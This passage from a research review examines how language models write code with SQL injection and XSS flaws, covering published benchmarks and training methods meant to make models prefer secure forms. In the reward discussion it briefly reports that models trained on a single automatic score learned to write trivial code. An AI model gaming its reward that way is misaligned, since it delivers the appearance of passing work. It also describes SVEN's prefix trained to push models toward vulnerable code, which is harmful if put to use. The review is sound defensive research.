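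The analyser is another source of error. It follows data from one function to another but ignores the order of statements and which branches a program takes, so it could flag a value that the program had already checked. The company says it chose flaws that its analyser detects very accurately. The analysis doesn't test whether the code works, so a function that never ran its query would pass as secure. In a manual check of a small subset, such answers were extremely rare.

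According to Vonk, the October post concluded that a middling model combined with the company's scanner does better than the best model without one. That may be true, but the company has an obvious commercial interest in saying it because it sells scanners.

Vonk also found that the October averages are inconsistent. The overall pass rate was 62%, but the rates for the four flaws in the table average 50.4%. The summer report has the same problem, with an overall rate of 56% and an average of 49% across the flaws. Since each flaw has the same number of tasks, the two figures in each report should nearly match.

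The headline figures and the figures for each flaw probably describe different sets of models. The 11 newest models in the summer report average 56.3%, and the 18 models in the October test average 62.1%, both matching the headline figures. The figures for each flaw probably include every model the company has tested since the series began, many of them long out of date.

If so, the newest models are a good deal better at avoiding XSS than 18% suggests. By spring 2026 the company had tested more than 150 models, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Suppose that the total had reached 180 by October, including the 18 new ones. To raise the average for all 180 from 15.4% to 18%, the new models would need to average about 42%:

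(162 × 15.4% + 18 × 42%) / 180 ≈ 18%

The same calculation gives the new models about 94% on SQL injection and an average of 61% across all four flaws, close to the 62% in the headline. This is a rough reconstruction from rounded figures, and a different total would change it. But it explains both sets of averages, and it makes it harder to defend describing XSS as a fixed limitation. The newest models would still fail more than half of the XSS tasks.

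The top score has risen less than the average. Veracode (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had reached a record 73%, up from a previous high of 68%. But according to the company's own summer report, GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% the year before.

### Attacks on working programs

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. The researchers wrote 28 specifications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a product catalogue, and asked for each one in 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. They then ran each program and sent it requests, first to check whether it worked and then to attack it.

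In the calculator task, for example, a functional test sends the program `3 + 4 - 2` and expects 5. An attack sends Python code instead of a sum, and succeeds if the program passes its input to Python's `eval` function. An analyser might raise a false alarm about such a program, but a successful attack proves that the flaw is real. A failed attack does not prove that the program is safe, because another attack might have worked.

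SQL injection was uncommon in every framework, affecting between 0% and 11% of working programs. XSS was very common in some of them:

| Framework | Working programs with XSS |
|---|---|
| Flask (Python) | 99% |
| Django (Python) | 96% |
| Rails (Ruby) | 44% |
| Lumen (PHP) | 38% |

The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The Django figure still needs explaining, because 96% of the programs had the flaw even though Django has escaped template output by default since 2008. The default must not have protected those programs.

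The programs probably never used Django's templates. The files that the benchmark's Django prompt listed included no templates, and a model following the list would have had to build its pages in ordinary Python code, perhaps like this:

```python
def show_post(request, post_id):
    post = Post.objects.get(id=post_id)
    return HttpResponse(f"<h1>{post.title}</h1>")
```

The second line fetches the post through Django's object-relational mapper, which turns `post_id` into a parameter. The third joins the title into a string of HTML and sends it straight to the browser, as the Laravel search page did. One function can thus benefit from the framework's database default and bypass its template default. In a template, the same heading would be safe:

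```django
<h1>{{ post.title }}</h1>
```

Flask makes the bypass even easier, because it treats any string that a function returns as a web page. The benchmark's Rails programs used a mode meant for services that return data instead of pages, so they may also have made little use of Rails' escaping templates. Asking a model for an ordinary Django or Rails site with a folder of templates could produce very different results.

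Lumen, a small framework related to Laravel, is the only PHP framework in the benchmark. Few of the Lumen programs worked, so 38% is a very loose estimate. If six of 16 working programs had the flaw, for instance, the usual 95% interval would run from about 15% to 65%. The figure is too uncertain to show that models escape more reliably in PHP than in Ruby, although the difference from Django and Flask is large.

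The rate of SQL injection flaws was low on average, but it also varied by task. In the forum task, 21% of working programs had one, about twice the highest rate for any framework. Vero and colleagues don't explain why.

### Both flaws in the same programs

A comparison of the two flaws is fairer if the same programs face both kinds of attack, as they do in *AutoBaxBuilder*. For that paper, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write new tests and attacks for the 28 original specifications, and ran them against programs from older models and more recent ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

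A language model writing the attacks could mistake a harmless program for a vulnerable one, so the researchers tried each attack on a pair of programs. The model made the second program by copying the first and repairing the flaw, or adding it if the first was safe. It worked from a description of the flaw, without seeing the attack. The researchers kept an attack only if it succeeded against the vulnerable program and failed against the safe one. They then examined all 71 resulting security tests by hand and found one that was unsound.

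In two of the tasks, the programs faced attacks of both kinds:

| Task | Working programs | Resisted SQL injection | Resisted XSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | 122 | 117 (96%) | 46 (38%) |
| Recommendation service | 135 | 129 (96%) | 46 (34%) |

The models, frameworks and specifications in each row are the same for both flaws, so none of them can explain the difference. Veracode's analyser doesn't explain it either. At least on these two tasks, models protected the database almost every time but left the page open to injection in about two-thirds of programs.

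The same study also reports much lower figures, with XSS in 12% to 14% of all working programs and SQL injection in 0% to 1%. These percentages count programs from every task, including the many tasks for which there was no XSS attack. They are useful for comparing flaws within the benchmark, but they don't measure the chance that a page written by a model is vulnerable.

The number of programs classified as insecure also more than doubled with the new attacks. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to more thorough attacks and to testing for more kinds of flaw. The original attacks therefore probably missed some flaws, although the researchers don't report how many of these were injection flaws.

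Avoiding SQL injection didn't make the programs secure overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the study's 40 new tasks. Of its programs, 83% passed the functional tests, but only 36% both passed those tests and resisted every attack. On the original tasks, the most common flaw by far was failing to reject invalid input, which the attacks exposed in 34% to 48% of working programs.

### When the framework does the escaping

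Coding agents now build whole applications, choosing libraries and running tests as they go. In late 2025 the security company Tenzai had five agents build 15 applications, then attacked them and found no exploitable SQL injection or XSS. The agents had often failed to sanitise user input, but the front-end framework, which draws the page in the browser, escaped it on output.

That isn't necessarily careless programming, since the failure of magic quotes showed that escaping at the point of output is the better method. But the result is evidence that the framework stopped the attacks. It doesn't establish that the agents would have escaped the same text when writing HTML by hand.

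Fifteen applications are also a small sample. Even if they were independent, finding no flaw in any of them would be consistent with flaws in up to about 18% of applications. The uncertainty is larger because all 15 came from only five agents and so were not fully independent.

A simple calculation separates what the model and the framework contribute. Call the share of outputs that pass through an escaping template engine *e*. For the rest, the model has to escape by hand, and it does so correctly with probability *h*. Leaving aside raw tags and places where HTML escaping is the wrong treatment, the share of outputs with a flaw is:

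(1 − *e*) × (1 − *h*)

Suppose a model escapes by hand 40% of the time. If it builds every page from strings, *e* is zero and 60% of its outputs have a flaw. If 95% of its outputs pass through an engine, the flawed share drops to 3%, although the model is no better at escaping. Improving its manual escaping from 40% to 80% would reduce the flawed share to 20% in the first case and 1% in the second.

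| | Escapes by hand 40% of the time | Escapes by hand 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No template engine | 60% | 20% |
| Engine handles 95% of outputs | 3% | 1% |

These numbers are invented, but they help explain why Vero and colleagues found XSS in nearly every Django program while Tenzai found none in its applications. *e* was probably close to 0 in the Django programs and close to 1 in Tenzai's applications. Newer models and agents may also have contributed to Tenzai's result, and neither test measured *h* separately.

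The model also influences *e*. If it chooses React for a new application, that decision makes most of its later output safe, even if it chose React only because React is popular. In an existing application, somebody else has usually made that decision. A model working on an old PHP site that prints everything with `echo` doesn't get this protection unless it first moves the page to a template engine.

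The model contributes more to preventing SQL injection. Flask doesn't come with a database mapper, so a model using it has to choose one or write the parameters itself, yet SQL injection was as rare in the Flask programs as in the others. Most answers to the fill-in tasks also avoided the flaw, although those tasks provided no application. But the models could send values separately from the query only because the libraries allowed it, which PHP's old `mysql_query` did not.

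Running tests and revising the code doesn't reliably remove the remaining flaws. von Arx and colleagues gave the original tasks to two agents, GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, and told both to write their own security tests, which is more help than most users give. Against the original attacks, the secure-and-correct rate was 59% for GPT-5 and 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked for a single answer with a general security reminder, the models scored 52% and 70%, so the agent setup improved GPT-5's results and worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The published comparison combines all flaws, so we can't tell from it whether the agents handled XSS better.

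### GPT-4 and plain PHP

*LLMs in Web Development* (2024), the largest study of PHP code from a language model, is now mainly of historical interest. Tóth, Bisztray and Erdődi had GPT-4 write 2,500 small PHP websites. They ran each site in a container, a closed environment on their own machines, and attacked it with the automatic scanner Burp Suite. They also used static analysis and read some of the code, looking for SQL injection, XSS and unsafe file uploads.

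Burp Suite scans showed that an attacker could compromise 11.56% of the sites outright. With the static analysis added, 26% had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit through the web. File uploads were the worst part, with 78% of them insecure.

These percentages combine several kinds of flaw and count whole sites, so they are not comparable with the pass rates on fill-in tasks. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models program far better. The study is still useful as a record of what an early model did with plain PHP, where neither queries nor output is safe by default. Newer tests provide little evidence about that setting because Veracode leaves PHP out and BaxBench includes it only through the few working Lumen programs.

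### Where the habits come from

People were copying unsafe PHP from the web long before language models were trained on it. In 2017, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues traced some of this copying in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*. They took a handful of highly ranked tutorials whose example code had SQL injection or XSS flaws, searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub for code with nearly the same structure, and found 117 vulnerabilities that closely resembled the examples.

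That is a small number for so many projects, but the search started from only a few tutorials and would miss copies that programmers had rewritten. Copying also makes a flawed example more common in public code. If developers later train a language model on that code, the training data contains the mistake in both the tutorial and the projects that copied it. The study did not involve language models, so its relevance to them is an inference from how they learn.

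Frequency alone can't explain what models write. Most of the PHP files that Momeni and colleagues examined contained queries built by joining strings, and a model that reproduced the most common pattern would presumably join strings much more often than current models do. Models may have learned to use query parameters from newer code in other languages, from forum answers that warn against joining strings, or from post-training.

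XSS may have the opposite problem, because the safe code is so inconspicuous. A parameterised query has a visible mark of safety, the question mark or named placeholder, and a model can learn to put it there. An auto-escaping template has no such mark. These four lines all print a comment, but only the first two escape it:

```text
<p>{{ comment }}</p>       Django or Twig template: escaped
<p>{comment}</p>           React: escaped
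f"<p>{comment}</p>"        Python string: not escaped
`<p>${comment}</p>`        JavaScript string: not escaped
```

The React line and the Python line differ only in the `f` and the quote marks around the HTML. Training on a lot of safe React code gives a model thousands of correct examples of inserting values into HTML without an escaping function. If the model uses the same pattern in a Python string, it produces an XSS flaw. Secure defaults may therefore have made the examples less useful to both models and people for learning to write HTML without those defaults.

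This hypothesis would be easy to test. Researchers could ask the same model for the same page in two versions of a Django project, one with a template folder and one without, and count how often it escapes by hand in the second. Vonk has a more optimistic explanation for the October gains: models that have seen enough recent code choose the template or `textContent` more often on their own. Both explanations could be true, since a model can get better at choosing tools that escape for it and still be unreliable when it has to escape by hand.

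## Training a model to prefer the safe form

Researchers have trained small open models to write the safe form almost every time on tasks that resemble the training examples. The gains are less reliable for kinds of flaw that the training left out, and no method reduces the probability of the unsafe form to zero. Blade and Twig made escaping the usual result by changing what the code means. Most of these training methods also make the safe form usual, but they do it by changing how often the model writes that form.

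### Cleaning the code a model learns from

Before training starts, a developer can run a static analyser over the collected code and drop or repair whatever it flags. The training method stays the same, but the model sees fewer queries built by joining strings.

Analysing public code on a large scale is difficult. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, searched more than 145 million changes on GitHub for security fixes and used keywords and size limits to narrow them to 150,000. They then ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, on the programs before and after each change. It could process only 25,000 repositories, and most of the others failed because they depended on libraries it could not find. CodeQL confirmed 1,211 fixes, of which the researchers kept 465 after removing errors and surplus examples of common flaws. Missing libraries would presumably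 also limit a filter for a model's whole training collection.

Dropping every suspicious file would also discard most examples of PHP querying a database. Of the GitHub files with SQL that Momeni and colleagues examined, 91% joined strings somewhere, which a strict filter would flag.

Rewriting unsafe code keeps the examples in the training data. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-R1 repair real vulnerable functions over several rounds. They checked the repairs with CodeQL and read a sample by hand. They used the results for training after pretraining, but the same procedure could also prepare public code for pretraining.

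Carelessly collected training data can produce a worse model. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) picked 803 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs by hand from existing datasets and compared them with all 15,207 pairs from the same sources. The model trained on the larger set was worse at both security and ordinary programming. Many of the "fixes" in that set had nothing to do with security. One had been included because its description contained the words "path" and "fix", although the programmer had only renamed a directory.

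Filtering joined queries out of the training data, like PHP's removal of the `mysql_` functions, does not rule out the unsafe form. PHP 7 still runs a joined string passed to `mysqli_query`, and a model that has never seen a joined query has still seen millions of joined strings elsewhere and could put one in a query.

### SVEN's removable prefix

He and Vechev used their 803 pairs to train SVEN, an early method whose results are now dated. SVEN adds a short sequence of numbers, called a prefix, which the model processes like text placed before the user's request. The prefix is about 0.1% of the model's size, and the model itself stays unchanged. The researchers trained one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code, the second to test how far an attacker could push a model toward writing insecure code.

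Each training pair shows a program before and after a fix. Two parts of SVEN's training act on the tokens that the fix changed. One makes those tokens more probable under the matching prefix, and the other makes them less probable under the opposite prefix. A third part keeps the model's predictions on the unchanged tokens close to the original model's, to preserve its ability to program.

The main test had 18 tasks covering nine kinds of flaw, and CodeQL was used to check whether the generated code was secure. CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the vulnerable one. SQL injection and XSS had two tasks each, and with the secure prefix the rate on all four was 100% or nearly so. General ability fell slightly. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share solved at the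 first attempt dropped from 14.0% to 11.7%.

In one of the XSS tasks, the model had to set up Jinja2, a Python template engine that escapes HTML only if the programmer turns escaping on, which is the safe choice. Training can therefore reduce XSS by teaching a model to use the framework's protection, even if the model gets no better at escaping by hand.

He and Vechev also varied one of the SQL tasks in 16 ways, for example by misspelling the comments or by placing a function with an unsafe query earlier in the file. With the secure prefix, the model avoided SQL injection every time. That is encouraging, since a model tends to continue in the style of the surrounding code. But one unsafe function pushes the model toward unsafe code much less than an old PHP project with hundreds of queries built by joining strings.

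SVEN makes a safe form available alongside the old one, as PHP did when it added mysqli and PDO beside its old database functions. Somebody still has to attach the prefix. A company could make it the default for its own users by attaching it to every request, but anyone running the same model without it would get the old behaviour.

### SafeCoder's two losses

He, Vero and colleagues built the habit into the model's own parameters. Their method, SafeCoder, also learns from pairs and also dates from before 2025. Each example consists of a request *i*, a secure program *s* and a vulnerable program *v* that does the same job. Training minimises the sum of two quantities, called losses:

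```text
L_sec = − Σ m_t · log P(s_t | s_<t, i)
L_vul = − Σ n_t · log(1 − P(v_t | v_<t, i))
```

*P* is the probability the model gives to the token at position *t*, given the request and the earlier tokens. The masks *m* and *n* are 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for the rest, so only the differing tokens affect the losses. The first loss falls as the secure tokens become more probable, and the second falls as the vulnerable tokens become less probable.

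Here is how that works for an invented pair in Python:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_id)      # vulnerable
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))   # secure
```

The lines are identical up to the space after the equals sign. Then the secure line continues with a question mark and the vulnerable one with a closing quote mark. Suppose the model gives the question mark a probability of 60% and the quote mark 40%. At this position, using natural logarithms, the losses are:

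- L_sec = −log(0.6) ≈ 0.51
- L_vul = −log(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.51

If training raises the probability of the parameter to 98% and lowers that of the unsafe form to 2%, each loss drops to about 0.02.

The remaining 2% is hard to remove. The second loss pushes down the quote mark's score in proportion to its current probability, so the push at 2% is a twentieth of what it was at 40%. The formula that turns scores into probabilities also never produces an exact zero. SafeCoder therefore makes the unsafe form less likely without making it impossible, whereas a deprecated function can eventually be removed from a language.

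Training only on security examples could damage a model's other abilities, so SafeCoder mixes them with ordinary examples of requests and good answers, using a separate, standard loss for the ordinary ones. The 1,268 security examples cover 25 kinds of flaw in six languages, none of which is PHP.

The researchers tried this on six models with between one and seven billion parameters. They sampled 100 programs from each model for each of 60 tasks and checked them with CodeQL. Models with only ordinary training on requests and answers wrote secure code 59% to 70% of the time, while those trained with SafeCoder did so 89% to 93% of the time. The share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. Removing the second loss lowered the security score from 92.1% to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 79.0% for Phi-2.

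### SQL injection and XSS under SafeCoder

For StarCoder-1B, He and colleagues published the result of every task, which makes it possible to separate the two flaws. The figures are the share of programs that CodeQL judged secure:

| Flaw | Task | Ordinary training | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | Add a menu option (JavaScript) | 0% | 100% |
| XSS | Ask for a user name (Go) | 0% | 100% |
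| XSS | Return a page (Java) | 16% | 100% |
| XSS | Build HTML (Ruby) | 100% | 100% |
| XSS | Greet a user (Python) | 91% | 100% |
| XSS | Set up Jinja2 (Python) | 100% | 100% |
| SQL injection | Search by category (JavaScript) | 100% | 100% |
| SQL injection | Find a user (Ruby) | 100% | 100% |
| SQL injection | Select items (Go) | 81% | 5% |
| SQL injection | Unsubscribe an address (Python) | 100% | 100% |
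| SQL injection | Store a message (Python) | 100% | 100% |

The average for XSS rose from 51% to 100%, but the average for SQL injection fell from 96% to 81%, entirely because of the Go task. When the researchers trained the same model on He and Vechev's older examples alone, it scored 100% on that task, so the new examples probably caused the drop. Only eight of the new examples showed SQL injection in Go, and the researchers repeated them in training to give rare combinations more weight. If the model learned the wrong pattern from a few of those eight, nothing else in the data would have corrected it.

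The XSS result counts against Veracode's view that the flaw is an architectural limitation. A model with one billion parameters, very small even for 2024, learned to avoid XSS in every task after seeing fewer than 200 XSS examples. It is unlikely to have learned from so few examples how to trace data through an application, but escaping every value would have been enough to avoid XSS.

However, the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers used CodeQL both to choose most of the new training examples and to grade the tests, so the model may have learned to write what CodeQL recognises as safe. They discarded programs that did not compile or parse but did not check whether the rest worked as intended, so a greeting page that left out the visitor's name would have counted as free of XSS.

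### Learning from preferences

Fixes from GitHub correct mistakes that people made, which may differ from those a particular model makes. *ProSec* (2024) describes a way to train a model on its own mistakes. The model answers invented programming tasks designed to expose its weaknesses. Its vulnerable answers, their repairs and its normal code then become pairs in which one answer is preferred. This produced a dataset seven times the size of SafeCoder's. The training takes place after all other post-training, so a developer can add it to a finished model.

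A common objective for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Training starts from a copy of the model that stays frozen. If *P* is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole answer and *P*₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer, the loss for a secure answer *s* and a vulnerable answer *v* is:

```text
L = log(1 + exp(−λ · [log(P(s) / P₀(s)) − log(P(v) / P₀(v))]))
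```

The first ratio is above 1 if the secure answer has become more probable since training began, and the second is above 1 if the vulnerable answer has. The loss falls as the first ratio grows relative to the second. λ sets how strongly a change in the ratios affects the loss.

In the order query example, the frozen copy might give the parameterised version a probability of 60% and the joined version 40%. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.25. The first is six times the second, so with λ set to 1 the loss falls to log(1 + 1/6), or about 0.15.

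DPO compares only the two answers in the pair, so its loss can fall even when the model writes the secure answer less often. Suppose the probabilities had moved to 30% and 3% instead. The ratios would be 0.5 and 0.075, and the loss would be slightly lower still, at about 0.14, even though the model would write the parameterised version half as often as before. The other 67% would go to other answers. One of them might insert the order number with Python's string formatting, which is just as open to injection as joining with a plus sign. SafeCoder's first loss would penalise this shift, because it depends directly on the probability of the secure tokens. Taking the vulnerable answers from the model itself, as *ProSec* does, also helps, because the pairs then cover the unsafe forms the model actually uses.

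*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that applies a DPO-style loss at the exact points where a program could go wrong. A language model reads a secure program and marks where a careless programmer might have introduced a flaw. In the order query, that would be just before the question mark. The model in training then continues the program from the marked point, and the loss teaches it to prefer the original ending to its own. After each round, the improved model writes the endings for the next one, a process the researchers call self-play.

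They trained CodeLlama-7B for Python on SafeCoder's examples and tested it on 121 prompts, again with CodeQL as judge:

| Training | Secure programs |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Imitating secure code | 57.0% |
| Self-play without marked points | 69.6% |
| SafeCoder | 73.7% |
| Self-play with marked points | 75.8% |

Training the model to imitate secure code barely helped, presumably because most tokens in a secure program have nothing to do with security. Self-play beat SafeCoder by only two or three programs out of 121, too few to show that it is better.

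The procedure also assumes that the model's own ending is the worse one, and the algorithm, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has no step that checks this. A model that already writes parameters almost every time would mostly produce safe endings, and the training would teach it to prefer one safe query to another. The researchers acknowledge that the examples become less challenging as the model improves.

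In a separate test on C and C++ programs, with a language model as judge, they counted 16 XSS flaws after self-play with marked points and 36 after self-play without them. They list XSS among the flaws that suit their method because the mistake and its effect are close together in the code. The method did worse on memory errors whose cause and effect are many lines apart.

### Rewards from analysers and tests

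Reinforcement learning is training with rewards. It needs no model answer to imitate, but the choice of score matters a great deal. Suppose a program earns one point for passing its functional tests and another if an analyser finds no flaw:

| Answer to the order task | Tests | Analyser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined query | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty function | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameterised query | 1 | 1 | 2 |

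If the analyser alone scored the code, an empty function would tie for first place. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found that training on a single automatic score had led some models to write trivial code.

*PurpCode* (2025) first teaches a model detailed written rules for safe code, then has it practise applying them in reinforcement learning, with rewards for secure and working code and for resisting requests for help with attacks. The paper reports large improvements in safety with little loss of usefulness. Quan and colleagues later tested a 14-billion-parameter version, and 52.0% of its Python programs were both secure and correct. Their comparison does not include the same model's score before the training, so it does not show how much the training added.

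According to Quan and colleagues, *PurpCode* builds on GRPO, a technique in which the model answers the same request several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If six of eight answers use parameters and score 2, and two join strings and score 1, the average is 1.75. Training then makes the six answers above the average more probable and the two below it less probable. But if the model joins strings only 2% of the time, none of the eight answers will do so in about 85% of cases (0.98^8). If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from them. Like SafeCoder's second loss, this training weakens as the flaw becomes rare.

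A single score for a whole program also doesn't tell the model which line was wrong. Quan and colleagues tried to fix this with a method they named SRCode. The model first practises finding and repairing flaws in examples drawn from 3,289 real code samples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, another language model, the teacher, reads each program and picks out the tokens that make it secure. Every token then receives its own reward:

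```text
r = r_orig + r_plus + r_minus
```

Here `r_orig` is the usual reward, `r_plus` is a fixed bonus for tokens that the teacher picked out, and `r_minus` is a penalty that applies only if the teacher finds a vulnerability. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

| Test | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | SRCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and correct, C/C++ (CWEval) | 28.9% | 26.9% | 38.5% |
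| Secure and correct, Python (CWEval) | 45.0% | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Secure (CodeLMSec) | 75.9% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Secure (CyberSecEval) | 61.9% | 65.8% | 74.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised both security-only scores, but the secure-and-correct rate barely changed in Python and fell slightly in C and C++. SRCode improved all four scores, partly because of its extra practice at finding and repairing flaws. With that practice but without the token rewards, the secure-and-correct rate in C and C++ was 30.8%, so the token rewards appear to have added about eight percentage points. These scores combine many kinds of flaw, and most of the work concerned C and C++, where memory errors matter more than injection.

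The rewards are less precise than the name "token-level" suggests. SRCode divides the penalty for a flaw equally among all the tokens in the program. In a query built by joining strings, the plus sign that causes the injection is penalized no more than the name of the function around it. The bonus is more precise, but the formula doesn't limit how many tokens can receive it. Code that escapes a comment twice might therefore receive a larger bonus than code that escapes it once, even though visitors would see `O&#039;Reilly` instead of `O'Reilly`. The teacher could prevent this by ignoring the second call.

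### DeepGuard and the inner layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the last one produces the probabilities for the next token. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspected that the last layer is a poor place to look for signs of a vulnerability, because it is geared towards predicting text. They trained a simple classifier on each layer of five models to distinguish vulnerable code from secure code. In four of the models, the signal was strongest in an earlier layer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the classifier's confidence peaked at 0.89 in layer 9 of 36 and fell to 0.33 in the last.

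DeepGuard combines the language model's top four layers and feeds the result to a small network that gives each token a security score. In one example, the score drops sharply at the plus signs and the variable in a query built by joining strings. Training on He and Vechev's 803 pairs of secure and vulnerable programs pushes the average score of each secure program above that of its vulnerable counterpart. Training also includes the usual next-token loss on the secure programs and a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

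In the four models where Huang and colleagues found that the signal peaked earlier, the top four layers don't include the peak, so the layers where the signal was strongest played no direct part. Using four layers still worked better than using only the last, with secure-and-correct rates of 80.7% and 73.8% respectively on the model Seed-Coder-8B.

DeepGuard also steers the model while it writes. During training, DeepGuard assigns each token in the vocabulary a value between −1 and 1, depending on whether the token appears more in secure or in vulnerable programs. The small network estimates how risky each user request is, and DeepGuard then adds these values to the model's token scores, with more weight for riskier requests.

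On 18 tasks with both functional tests and security checks, the secure-and-correct rate rose for all five models, by between 1.6 and 19 percentage points. The largest gain was on Seed-Coder-8B, and there the researchers also tried the trained model with the steering switched off:

| Seed-Coder-8B | Correct | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.9% | 61.8% |
| Trained, steering off | 84.8% | 61.5% |
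| Trained, steering on | 86.6% | 80.7% |

Without steering, the trained model did no better than the original. In this model at least, the gain came from adjusting its choices as it wrote, and training left no lasting preference for the safe form.

The list is as indiscriminate as magic quotes were. `format` has the lowest value because Python programmers often use it to build unsafe queries, but the list also penalises `sql`, `request` and `.join`. A safe program may store its query in a variable called `sql`, and a programmer who needs a list of placeholders for an `IN` condition may well create it with `.join`. Steering can also make a model worse at ordinary programming. On HumanEval, the trained Seed-Coder-8B solved 79.6% of the problems at the first attempt with steering off and 72.1% with it on.

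Steering cannot forbid the unsafe form because its adjustments are too small. Each lies between −1 and 1, so steering can reverse the order of two tokens only if their original scores were within two points of each other. In a file full of concatenated queries, the model may score the token that begins another one more than two points above the safe alternative.

### Flaws and languages outside the training data

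A template engine escapes a value whether or not its developers ever saw an attack like the one it stops. Training depends on examples, so several teams tested their models on kinds of flaw that they had left out. SVEN and SafeCoder gave mixed results:

| Method and model | Secure before | Secure after |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B, 4 new kinds of flaw | 53.4% | 77.1% |
| SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B, 13 other new kinds | 49.1% | 57.3% |
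| SafeCoder, StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| SafeCoder, Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% |

For SafeCoder, "before" means the same model with ordinary training only. He and colleagues, who developed SafeCoder, concluded that it does not generalise well across kinds of flaw. Self-play looked better on CodeLlama-7B, where it cut the number of flaws found in a test of 40 new kinds from 64 to 34. On the more recent Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it cut the number only from 30 to 26, and imitating secure code raised it to 58. Huang and colleagues report that DeepGuard still worked well on four kinds of flaw that it had not trained on.

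The training data for SVEN, SafeCoder and DeepGuard included both SQL injection and XSS, so the tests don't show whether learning to use query parameters also makes a model better at escaping HTML. That seems unlikely, because the two habits look very different in code.

Transfer between languages matters more for PHP, which is absent from the data for all three methods. One of SafeCoder's comparisons gives a hint. He and Vechev's older examples of XSS came from Python, C and C++. Training StarCoder-1B on those security examples alone, without the new ones, had very different effects on the XSS tasks in other languages:

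| XSS task | Ordinary training | Older examples only | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 16% | 92% | 100% |
| Go | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| JavaScript | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The preference for the safe form carried over from Python well to Java, partly to Go and hardly at all to JavaScript. Each language had only one task, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the languages. Still, a developer who wants a model to write safe PHP would be unwise to rely on Python examples, especially since PHP examples are easy to produce.

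Chen and colleagues claim broader transfer, from C and C++ to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. But they report the same CodeLlama-7B counts for the transfer test as for the C and C++ test: 115 flaws before training, 103 after plain self-play and 94 with marked points. Identical results on two sets of programs are very unlikely, so one set of figures is probably a mistake, and the claim is hard to assess.

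### Commercial models

All the before-and-after figures above come from open models with eight billion parameters or fewer. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether self-play would help much larger models. These experiments also do not explain why leading commercial models now usually write parameterised queries.

GitHub took a different approach with its coding assistant, Copilot. In February 2023 it announced a system that blocks insecure patterns in Copilot's suggestions. It covered SQL injection, unsafe file paths and passwords written into the code, but not XSS. The only account He and Vechev could find was a brief description in a blog post, without any evaluation.

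Such a filter probably acts after the model has written its suggestion, so it doesn't require any change to the model's training. It is also the only measure here that forbids the unsafe form outright. But it looks for known patterns, so unlike Google's ban on calls to the old query function, it can miss a joined query written in an unfamiliar way.

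## Whether the trained gains survive independent testing

The researchers who developed the training methods in the previous section also measured most of the gains, often with an analyser that had helped choose the training examples. Independent tests suggest smaller gains. When one researcher compared the methods on a current model, the better ones raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct, but asking the model without this security training a few times and keeping the best answer worked about as well.

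### Asking four times

Researchers call this simple alternative best-of-n sampling. Kadam, whose October 2026 review also includes new experiments, used a version with three steps:

1. The model answers the same request n times.
2. A program runs each answer on the examples in the request and drops the answers that fail.
3. Static analysers check the remaining answers, and the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings wins.

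Sampling helps because a model's answers vary. If a model writes a parameterised query 80% of the time and the analysers always recognise one, the chance that at least one of four independent answers is safe is 1 − 0.2^4, or 99.8%. Real gains are much smaller because a model that gets a task wrong once tends to get it wrong again, and because analysers miss flaws.

Many published techniques call the model several times per task, for example to write a program, criticise it and revise it. Comparing such a technique with a single answer gives the technique extra attempts. A matched budget gives both the same number of calls.

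Kadam tested 66 published techniques for making code more secure, faster or easier to read, all on one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. By simple averages, 51 of them beat a single answer on everything they targeted. Against best-of-n, which used an average of 4.2 calls per task, only one technique did better on its main target by more than the 95% margin of error. Another 22 did worse by more than that margin, and the other 43 fell within it. The one that did better, CodeChain, targets readability rather than security. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 66 comparisons.

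That result understates the benefit of training. A trained model typically needs only one call per task because its developers did the extra work in advance, so it is fairer to compare it with one or two answers from the untrained model.

### Five trained methods on one model

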